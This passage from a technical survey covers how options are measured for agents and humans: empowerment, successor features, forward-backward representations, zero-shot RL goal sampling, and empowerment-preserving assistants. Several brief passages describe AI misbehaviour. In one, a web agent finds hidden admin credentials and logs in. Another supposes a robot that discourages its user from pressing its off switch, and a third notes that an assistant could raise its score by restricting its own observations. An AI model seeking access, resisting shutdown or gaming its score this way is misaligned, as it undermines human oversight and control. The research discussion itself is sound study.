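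In the games, where the goals came closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions, agents with more empowerment also tended to perform better. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell. Giving the agents more memory increased both empowerment and performance.

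With people's tasks, the results were mixed.

| Environment | What they compared | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Web: GitLab, Reddit, shop administration | Four models in each | 0.83–0.94 |
| Web: shopping | Four models | None (flat) |
| Web: all four sites pooled | 16 combinations of model and site | 0.39 |
| Tool use: airline and retail pooled | Six combinations of model and field | 0.71 |

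The high figures in the first row need some caution because Song and colleagues label them rank correlations, but four models without ties can only produce rank correlations in multiples of 0.2. The figures probably come from an ordinary correlation or from several estimates per model. The pooled correlation was 0.39, compared with −0.38 to 0.16 for the five simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited. Even so, 16 unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.39 about one time in seven.

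On Reddit, the results for individual models are less favourable to empowerment than the correlation suggests. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but it had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three. It took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward, but that reward was still twice GPT-4o-mini's.

Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs it left the test copy of the site, often for the real one. It could influence which page it visited next, but none of those pages could help with the task. For the shopping tasks, Song and colleagues suspect that the difficulty was reasoning about prices, which an agent may be unable to do even if it can open every page in the shop.

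The tool-use test compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, the larger models had both more empowerment and more reward. On retail tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment because they invented many invalid commands. Each command returned a different error message, so the actions strongly predicted the later observations. All three models completed between 3% and 7% of the retail tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment is not very informative when every model is failing. They also note that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, which empowerment does not capture.

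The measure did pick up when an agent gained administrator access. The researchers hid the administrator's username and password on another page of the test site, and GPT-4o found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (The estimate can fall below zero, the minimum for true empowerment.) A monitor could use such jumps to detect that an agent has gained access to something, without anyone listing in advance the kinds of access that matter. But an agent trained to maximise the same score would have a reason to look for passwords.

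## Successor features, random networks and the tasks people set

The guarantee for empowerment disappears when people's goals vary in only some respects. Any score built on random goals has a similar weakness if those goals differ too much from the tasks people set. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning have tested how much they differ, though for a different purpose. They train an agent before anyone has chosen its task, often on random goals, then give it a task and expect it to do well without further training.

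### Many goals from one prediction

Attainable utility preservation needs a separate set of learned values for each auxiliary goal. Successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), allow an agent to reuse one set of predictions for many goals. The designer describes each state by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, called features, such as the robot's position or whether the vase is intact. A goal is then a list of weights $w$, and the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of the features that the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$:

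$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The weights do not change over time, so they can be taken out of the sum:

$$Q^\pi_R(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a).$$

Once the agent has learned $\psi^\pi$, it can work out how well the policy serves any such goal by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results.

In Alice's errand, let one feature be 1 when the robot has the book and the other be 1 when the vase is intact. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot in Safe that does nothing gets totals of (10, 10). If it knocks the vase over at once, it gets (10, 1), because the vase is still intact at the first step. From Broken it can only get (10, 0). The table shows the best score from each state when each weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

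| Weights (book, vase) | Best from Safe | Best from Broken |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 20 | 10 |
| (1, −1) | 9 | 10 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −10 |
| (−1, −1) | −11 | −10 |
| Average | 4.5 | 0 |

The general form of the last row is an estimate of option value:

$$O(s) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_\pi\, w \cdot \psi^\pi(s)\right].$$

Here $\psi^\pi(s)$ is the list of totals when $\pi$ also chooses the first action. The expression is again the average optimal value, restricted to goals that are weighted sums of the features. Drawing another thousand goals takes little extra computation because the agent has already learned the totals.

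Finding the best policy for each $w$ is harder. Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies, and in each state the agent takes the action with the highest $w \cdot \psi^\pi$ of any policy in the library. The resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library. A later version trains one network that takes $w$ as an input and predicts the totals for the policy that suits $w$ best. In both cases the estimate covers only what the agent has learned to do. If a robot has never learned to arrange flowers, losing the vase they would go in will barely change its estimate.

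### A feature that nobody included

Suppose the features record only the robot's position, and the robot can move just as freely whether the vase is whole or broken. Every route it could take before breaking the vase is still open afterwards, with the same totals. The best $w \cdot \psi$ is therefore the same for every $w$, and breaking the vase changes the option value by exactly zero. Drawing more goals does not help, because none of them can mention the vase. (The random projection in SafeLife at least gave some weight to every part of the shrunken screen.)

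*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold for goals that the features cannot express exactly. In a simple version of the argument, if the true reward never differs from its closest match $w \cdot \phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the value of any policy under the two rewards differs by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that acts optimally for the match therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the true goal. The vase goal gives a reward of 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. Position carries no information about the vase's condition, so the closest match is 0.5 everywhere and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 10, which is also the maximum return on the vase goal, so the guarantee is of little help here.

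A network can learn the features instead, for example by compressing images or predicting the next state. But the training objective then determines which parts of the environment the features preserve, a problem that Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call the curse of $\phi$ in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

Forward-backward representations avoid choosing features by hand. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, which is the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend in each state $s'$. For any reward function at all,

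$$Q^\pi_R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

A full table of $M^\pi$ would be enormous, and each policy would need its own. Touati and Ollivier therefore train two networks whose outputs are short lists of $d$ numbers. The forward network $F$ describes where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B$ describes how a state can be reached. They train the networks so that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

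where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data and $z$ is a code for the goal. When somebody supplies a reward function, the agent computes $z$ as the average of $R(s)B(s)$ over the data, and then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. If the two networks fit exactly, this policy is optimal for every reward function.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact fit requires the list length $d$ to be at least the number of state-action combinations. The earlier room with a dial and a vase has 200 states, so even with only two actions, each list would need at least 400 numbers. In practice $d$ is often 50 or 100, for environments with far more states. They also prove that whenever the lists are shorter than this minimum, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some reward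 functions.

The vase can then disappear from the goal again. Suppose $B$ depends only on the robot's position, and the vase is broken in half of the training data at each position. If a goal gives a reward of 1 for an intact vase and −1 for a broken one, the positive and negative terms in the average of $R(s)B(s)$ cancel, so $z$ is zero and every action has a predicted value of zero. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. They also suggest restricting $B$ to part of the state when designers know that only that part matters. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, they gave it only the agent's position. This restriction makes learning easier in a game, but in a house it could remove the vase from every goal.

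Learned values can also be too high. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) reports that forward-backward methods overestimate the value of actions that do not appear in their training data. In a maze task, the predicted values rose as the data became scarcer and poorer, even though the agents performed badly. An option-value estimate from such a network could be highest where the robot has the least experience. If the robot has never seen a vase fall, the network might assign a high value to pushing one off a shelf. Jeen's remedy is to lower the predicted values of actions missing from the data.

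Zheng and colleagues looked at a different source of error. The forward network and the policies depend on each other, so training may not converge. Their simpler version learns the successor measure of one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once. In small test problems it came about 100,000 times closer to the correct answer, and across ten domains it did 24% better on new tasks on average. But it is less suitable for measuring option value, which depends on the agent using the goal at every later step. It predicts what happens if the agent chooses only its next action to suit the goal and then returns to the fixed policy.

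### What changes when the training goals change

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of different kinds of random goal in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. They drew goals from three families. With goal-reaching rewards, the agent has to get to one state. Linear rewards are random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state, and network rewards are the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. An encoder turns the rewards of 32 sample states into a code for the goal, and a policy learns to act on that code. The researchers did not use an independent random reward for each state, because a network cannot compress such a goal into a short code.

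They trained agents on different mixtures of these families, with the same total amount of training, and tested them on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In some tests, the robot had to reach a place or move in a given direction. In others, the rewards came from a noise generator. In the path tests, which the researchers designed by hand, the robot had to run along the edges of the maze, around a loop or through a central corridor.

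| Training goals | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Noise rewards | Paths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reaching | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Network | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goal-reaching and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

An agent that had practised reaching thousands of places was almost useless at following a path. This matters for relative reachability, which only uses goals about reaching states, because an agent may be able to reach every state and still be unable to do a task that depends on how it gets there. Random networks did much better on paths but worst on directions. The mixture of all three families had the best average, though adding random networks to the other two barely changed that average.

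Across mazes, walking robots and a simulated kitchen, the mixture averaged 57 out of 100, compared with 24 for forward-backward representations and 18 for successor features. The largest gap was in the kitchen, where a robot arm had to do seven jobs such as opening a microwave or flipping a light switch. The scores there were 66, 3 and 1, in the same order. But on tasks that required two simulated bodies to move at a certain speed, the mixture scored 34 and 20, while forward-backward representations scored 64 and 51.

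These goals also relied on human knowledge. Frans and colleagues set most of the weights in the linear rewards to zero to favour simple goals. In the maze, they left the robot's coordinates out of these rewards because including them made training unstable. For the speed tests, they added the body's speed to the encoder's input because the test rewards depended on it, so someone had to know which feature would matter, as with the vase. They call their choice of goals somewhat ad hoc and do not know whether a best general choice exists.

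In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) uses mathematics to ask which features give the best average performance for a stated goal distribution. A short code cannot distinguish every goal, so many goals share the same code and the agent must follow one policy for all of them. Ollivier proves that the best policy for such a group is the optimal policy for its average reward. Using successor features implicitly assumes white-noise rewards, where each state's reward is independent of the others, so the part of the reward that the features leave out averages to zero.

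This is why the vase disappears. Among white-noise goals with the same code, as many favour a broken vase as an intact one, so the average reward for keeping it intact is zero. Zero is the right compromise if the goals really are white noise. But if nine in ten of people's goals give an intact vase a reward of 1 and the rest give it −1, the average is 0.8, and an agent that treats it as zero is wrong even on average.

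White noise also leads to strange features. Suppose an agent can reach any state and stay there, cares mostly about the distant future and may use only one feature. Ollivier shows that the best feature is then zero everywhere except at two states. The agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. If rewards are independent and normal, its reward is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, but it has learned nothing about any other state. Smoother random rewards only change which two states the agent compares. If each goal is instead to reach a single state, a feature that gives every state a different number is enough.

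Ollivier recommends mixing several kinds of goal, but leaves open how much that would help and reports no experiments. Another suggestion is to penalise the variance of performance across goals, so that the agent does not do very badly on some of them. This addresses the weakness in the medicine example, where the average loss was small but the loss for one goal was large. For white noise, the penalty amounts to discouraging the agent from spending all its time in a few states.

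A designer can also take the goals from recorded behaviour. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, compared this with the usual practice of drawing $w$ uniformly from all directions in a space of $d$ features. They argue that most such directions have little to do with anything the agent can do. For a random $w$ of length 1, the variance of a policy's score across possible policies is on average

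$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the feature totals in each independent direction. Suppose the agent can affect only five of these directions, each with a variance of 1. With 50 features the average variance is 0.1, and with 1,000 it is 0.005. Good and bad policies then get nearly the same score, and errors in training can swamp the difference. (A designer could multiply every reward by $\sqrt{d}$ to restore the variance, but that would enlarge the errors too.)

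The method takes a short stretch of recorded behaviour, adds up its discounted features and uses the direction of the result as $w$, the goal for which that stretch scores highest. It then fits a smooth distribution to thousands of such goals and draws the training goals from it. The tests used three simulated bodies and ordinary tasks such as standing, walking, running and jumping.

| How they drew the goals | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
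|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| From whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| From short stretches | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| From a distribution fitted to short stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Across 15 comparisons, the fitted distribution improved performance by 20% on average. It did better in 13 and about the same in the other two. Mixing uniform goals back in usually made the agents worse. With 50 features, though, agents trained on uniform goals still reached 80% to 92% of the scores in the last row, so random goals covered these tasks fairly well. With 750 or more features, the agents trained on uniform goals almost completely failed on two of the three bodies, while those trained on fitted goals still performed well.

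The recordings came from an exploring program, not from people, so they show what a body can do, which rules out many pointless goals, but not what anyone wants it to do. If a household robot collected such data by exploring, every vase it broke would supply a training goal that favours breaking vases. Bendib and colleagues also note that possible but rare behaviour may be missing from the distribution. This is a serious drawback for a measure of option value, which should cover tasks that nobody has tried yet.

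Recordings of people bring the training goals closer to human ones. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used forward-backward representations to train an agent to control a simulated human body, rewarding movements that resembled those in about 29 hours of motion capture. They drew the training goals from recorded motions, states the agent had reached, and a uniform random distribution. They then tested the agent on 45 reward functions and 50 poses that it had not trained for.

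On the reward functions, the agent trained with human motion achieved 61% of the score of an agent trained from scratch for each one, and a larger version achieved 72%. Fifty people who watched clips of both agents judged that the two succeeded about equally often on these tasks. They found the agent trained with human motion more natural in 83% of cases, and the agent trained from scratch more natural in 4%. The reward functions did not mention natural movement, so the recordings supplied a preference that the designers had left out. But the agent trained with human motion had trouble with movements on the ground, which were far from the recorded ones. It also perceived only its own body and could not handle objects, so the experiment does not show whether human recordings would help to protect a vase.

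### Random networks that measure something else

Researchers also use networks with random weights for seemingly similar purposes that don't involve measuring an agent's options. In *On the Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021), Lyle, Rowland and colleagues had agents predict future totals of random signals while learning their task. This helped in Atari games where the agent seldom receives a reward. The agent has to learn how the game works to make these predictions, so its network develops features that also help with the task.

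*Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021) also randomised the actions on which the predictions depended. These predictions worked about as well as hand-designed auxiliary tasks. Even when the network that processed the screen learned from the random predictions alone, the agent did better than a standard agent that learned only from reward.

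This is good evidence that random targets can teach an agent about its surroundings. However, the predictions are about what will happen under a given behaviour, while option value depends on the best the agent could do for each goal. An agent can accurately predict that a broken vase will stay broken, but this gives it no reason to keep the vase whole.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used random networks to measure uncertainty in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They train several value networks and add a different fixed random network to each. Training cancels the random part where the agent has plenty of data, so the networks make similar predictions there. The random parts remain where data is scarce, and the resulting differences between predictions encourage the agent to explore.

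In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues measured novelty instead. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on them, so the agent gets the error as a bonus for finding new things. This method did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents exploring with this bonus made the recordings that Bendib and colleagues took from an existing public collection.

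In Alice's house, either signal could work against her. A robot that has never seen a broken vase would earn a novelty bonus for breaking one, and the bonus would fade only after it had broken enough vases for the result to be familiar. Similarly, if the networks' predictions about a falling vase differ, an exploring robot has a reason to drop one. A designer can instead use a random network to measure options, as Frans and colleagues did when they trained policies on network rewards. This requires treating the network's output as a goal and working out how much of it the agent could collect.

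### Goals that people make up

The tests so far used tasks that researchers wrote. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues instead asked online participants to invent single-player games in a simulated room with objects such as balls, blocks and a bin. They collected nearly a hundred games, many of which involved throwing or stacking things, and translated each into a short program that describes what the player must do and how to score it.

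Random goals rarely have this kind of structure. A person's goal may depend on only two or three details of a room. In a game about throwing balls into a bin, for example, the lamp, the curtains and nearly everything else in the room usually don't matter. Almost every random goal depends on every detail. Suppose we draw a goal for the room with the dial and the vase by tossing a coin for each of its 200 combinations. The goal doesn't depend on the vase only if the two tosses match at all 100 dial positions, which has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$.

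Human goals also depend on how events unfold over time. A game might give a point for each ball that the player throws into the bin from the doorway. A ball that somebody dropped in would end up in the same place, so a reward based on the final arrangement of the room would be the same in both cases. The state would have to include a record of where the throw began. The reward functions in most side-effect experiments use no such record, however many the designer draws.

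Davidson and colleagues built a model that generates new games by recombining parts of such programs. Human judges could not distinguish its games from people's when it stayed close to the kinds of games people had invented. A designer could draw auxiliary goals from a model like this instead of using random numbers. But games are a narrow sample of what people want. Someone who invents a ball game is unlikely to add a rule against breaking the lamp, because they take that for granted, and side-effect methods are supposed to protect these unstated wishes.

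### Evidence in place of random draws

Shah and colleagues' method could supply some of these unspoken goals by inferring Alice's preferences from the state of her room. For each possible set of preferences, the algorithm works out how she might have behaved before the robot arrived and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room as it is. It then favours the preferences that make the room's present state most likely.

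Suppose a person who does not care about the vase has a 5% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, while a careful person never breaks it. After 20 crossings, the vase would survive an indifferent person with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, so finding it intact multiplies the odds that Alice is careful by 2.8. After 100 crossings, the factor is about 169. If she never walks near the vase, the factor is 1 and the robot learns nothing, as happened in the experiment described earlier. The algorithm also needs to know how the room works, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it can infer a weight for the vase only if the designer has included the vase as a feature.

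Evidence of this kind may conflict with the reward that Alice wrote down. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied such conflicts in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*. Multiplying the probabilities from two sources works well if both are sound, but can give a confident wrong answer if one is not. Their algorithm, multitask inverse reward design, instead models a hypothetical person who acts partly on one reward function and partly on the other, in varying proportions, and infers the rewards that would explain such behaviour. This gives a wider goal distribution that keeps some weight on both sources. In a toy environment, the algorithm struck a good balance between caution and using what the sources had in common.

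Even weak evidence that a person values something can be enough to protect it when doing so gives up little reward. In Alice's errand, suppose the robot maximises the average reward over the goals she might have, and having the book is worth 1 per step. It then walks around the vase as long as an intact vase is worth more than 1/11 per step on average. This holds if there is a one-in-ten chance that she values the vase as much as the book and she is otherwise indifferent to it. Random weights of 1 and −1 average to zero, so with them the robot would walk straight through the vase.

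## Assistants that keep the user's options open

Most of the scores so far measure what the agent could still achieve, but a designer can instead measure what Alice could still achieve. Suppose the cupboard the robot locked in the earlier example holds seven things. While it is open, she can take out any one of them or none, so she has eight options, or 3 bits of empowerment. Locking it leaves her with 0 bits, so a robot that tries to preserve her empowerment has a reason to leave it open.

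Such a robot also has a reason to leave its off switch working, because the switch is one of Alice's options. But it may gain by discouraging her from using it. Suppose she can reach eight rooms with the robot's help and only two without it. Unless she can easily switch the robot on again, switching it off cuts her empowerment from at least 3 bits to 1 bit, so a robot that maximises her empowerment scores best if she never presses the switch.

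### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, gave an assistant the reward

$$R(s) = R_{\text{general}}(s) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s).$$

The first term covers requirements unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment. If heavy objects block a hallway, this assistant should move them so the person can walk wherever they like. It does not need to guess where the person is going or carry them there.

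The first test used a small grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The person heads straight for a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they lead to. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that infer the goal from the person's movements and with one that knows the goal. The table gives the share of runs in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those runs.

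| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.9 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it from all squares | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

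The assistants that inferred the goal failed when they put a block on the goal square. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further evidence and neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant always freed the person, but a person who started in the centre needed two and a half times as many steps as with the assistant that knew the goal. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods. Their test also somewhat favoured empowerment, because almost any way out helps a person who is boxed in.

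Counting arrangements does not work when positions vary continuously, so for a harder test Du and colleagues used the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. Variance is only a rough substitute for empowerment. If someone can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor, the variance is 25 and they have 1 bit of empowerment. If they can stop at any of 11 points a metre apart, the variance falls to 10 but their empowerment rises to 3.5 bits. Variance also rises when the wind blows people about, even though this gives them no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

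One test of the empowerment bonus used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program receives data on the craft's movement and the player's last 20 actions, but not on where the flags are, and can override the player. During training, every copilot received a reward for landing between the flags, and some also received the empowerment bonus. The experiment therefore tests empowerment only in combination with feedback about the goal, and a household robot might not have that feedback.

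The bonus helped simulated players most when they made random mistakes. A player who chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 12% of games when playing alone, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the empowerment copilot. The two copilots did about equally well with a player who was slow to change actions. Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot.

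The players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot made the craft steadier and slower but took away some of their control over moving left and right.

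### People who know what they want

Du and colleagues set the weight $c$ in these games to 0.001, the best of the values they tried between 0.00001 and 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and made the craft hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, but it stays put once it lands, so landing reduces the player's options even though the player wants to land.

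*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one. Many things people want involve giving up alternatives, and an assistant that only counts alternatives will treat every such commitment as a loss.

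*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewards a helper for increasing the choices of another agent, the leader. The paper measures choice by the number of states the leader might reach within $n$ steps if it follows its usual policy, or by the entropy of the leader's future state. The helper can estimate both by watching the leader, whereas the method in *AvE* needs a simulator. But entropy, unlike empowerment, includes changes that the leader does not control.

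In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. When the helper looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later steps, it opened the door in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. When it looked only a few steps ahead, with the same weight on later steps, it blocked the entrance to the corridor because the corridor offered the leader few places to go.

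The *AvE* assistant's behavior also depended on the horizon. Across horizons of 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and left the corridor clear only at 1 or 2. Only a two-step horizon worked in both grids, and a designer who did not know about the apple could not have known which horizon to choose.

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long horizon. This works in the corridor because the leader can walk out again, so going in removes few options in the long run. A long horizon would not help the family, because their choice is permanent.

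For larger games, they used only the entropy of the leader's next action. This measure can be lower when the leader has a clear goal, even if her options are the same. If Alice, the leader, is equally likely to walk in any of four directions, the entropy is 2 bits. If she walks towards the kitchen 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time, it is 0.24 bits. She could turn round just as easily in both cases, but a helper that maximises this measure has a reason to keep her undecided.

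It nevertheless worked well in their tests, probably because a leader in trouble usually has only one sensible move. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper trained to give the leader more choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to give the leader more choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers trained on its reward. The reward gave helpers a signal only when a pursuer caught the leader. In both games, though, the researchers calculated the leader's entropy directly from its program. They tested learning from observation only in simpler environments.

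### Learning from the person's actions

Myers and colleagues also base their score on what the person actually does, but use effective empowerment, which measures how much information the person's current action carries about a later state. They wanted a method that works with images and in large environments, where running random simulations or counting states is impractical.

Their method trains three networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The network $\phi$ summarises the current state $s$, the robot's action $a^R$ and the human's action $a^H$. The network $\phi'$ does the same without the human's action, and $\psi$ summarises a later state $g$. In training, each summary of the present has to pick out the state that really followed from a batch of other states. Like successor features, the summaries therefore describe what is likely to happen next. After enough training,

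$$\left(\phi(s,a^R,a^H) - \phi'(s,a^R)\right)\cdot\psi(g) \approx \log\frac{P(g \mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g \mid s,a^R)},$$

apart from a constant. The assistant receives the left-hand side as its reward. It learns to act by trial and error while the networks continue to train.

Suppose Alice ends up in the kitchen. An observer who had not seen her first step would have given this a 25% chance, and one who had seen it would have given it 50%. The robot's reward is then $\log 2$, or one bit. If the robot had closed every door except the kitchen's, Alice would have ended up there whatever she did, so both observers would have been certain and the reward would have been zero.

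Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this score puts a floor under the person's average reward $J$:

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the discounted total of effective empowerment, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that the horizon is very long. It also assumes that each possible goal divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, with every division equally likely.

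This last assumption fits few ordinary errands. In a grid of 25 squares, the chance that such a goal puts more than half its reward on a single square is $25/2^{24}$, or about one in 670,000. Yet Myers and colleagues tested the method with people who wanted to reach one particular square, which is this kind of goal. For other goal distributions, they say the score would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want, so the designer would have to know something about those goals. The theorem therefore does little to explain why the method worked in their experiments.

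They first tested the new method in the grid from *AvE*, with more blocks. With two blocks, both methods ended up performing about equally well, though the new one learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, while the *AvE* assistant did worse than one that moved at random.

The next test was Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people took the human's role. The table gives the average score in three kitchens. The reward-inference assistant tried to work out the human's reward function and optimise it.

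| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant improved on random actions by a modest 21% to 40%. The comparison does not include an assistant that knew the game's scoring rules, so it is unclear how much better an assistant could have done. In one kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a soup sooner, but following the human's lead gave the human's action more influence.

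Effective empowerment measures what people actually do, so it can fail to protect goals they do not have yet. If Alice has no use for the vase this month, none of her actions depends on it, and a robot that breaks it barely reduces her effective empowerment. Potential empowerment would reflect the loss, but it would also count options she will never use. Myers and colleagues also note that their method assumes the human and the assistant observe the same state, so an assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score by doing so.

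### Where a coding assistant stops

None of these tests used real people, so Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later tried a related idea with programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. A common complaint about coding assistants is that the programmer accepts a large block of suggested code, then has to find and fix the one wrong assumption in it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

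To train it, they take a finished program, cut it at a random point and ask a language model how likely the next piece of text is. The model sees only the code so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve. The assistant then learns to write the longest piece that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{piece} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the probability of the whole piece according to the language model. A higher threshold $\eta$ allows longer suggestions.

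With $\eta = 0.32$, the piece as a whole must have a probability of at least 0.8. Suppose the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.37. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In terms of empowerment, a programmer who types predictable text has little influence over how the program turns out. The information that the next token carries about the rest of the program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. So if the token is easy to predict, the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it.

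A token can be hard to predict and still matter very little. A programmer might call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", and the model may be as unsure about the name as about which algorithm the programmer will use. The rule stops the assistant at both points. The assistant can also continue past an important decision if most programmers make it the same way, even when this programmer wants something unusual.

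Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with other language models acting as the programmer. The programmer model accepted or rejected each suggestion, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems each pair solved. The last column gives the best result among the alternatives, which included untrained assistants and assistants trained to write pieces of fixed or random length.

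| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With the stopping rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The stopping rule had the best result in every row, though its lead in the fifth is about one standard error. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, so the assistants had more practice predicting this partner than they normally would. There was no comparison with a programmer working alone, so the results show that some assistants are better than others, but not that any of them is better than having no assistant.

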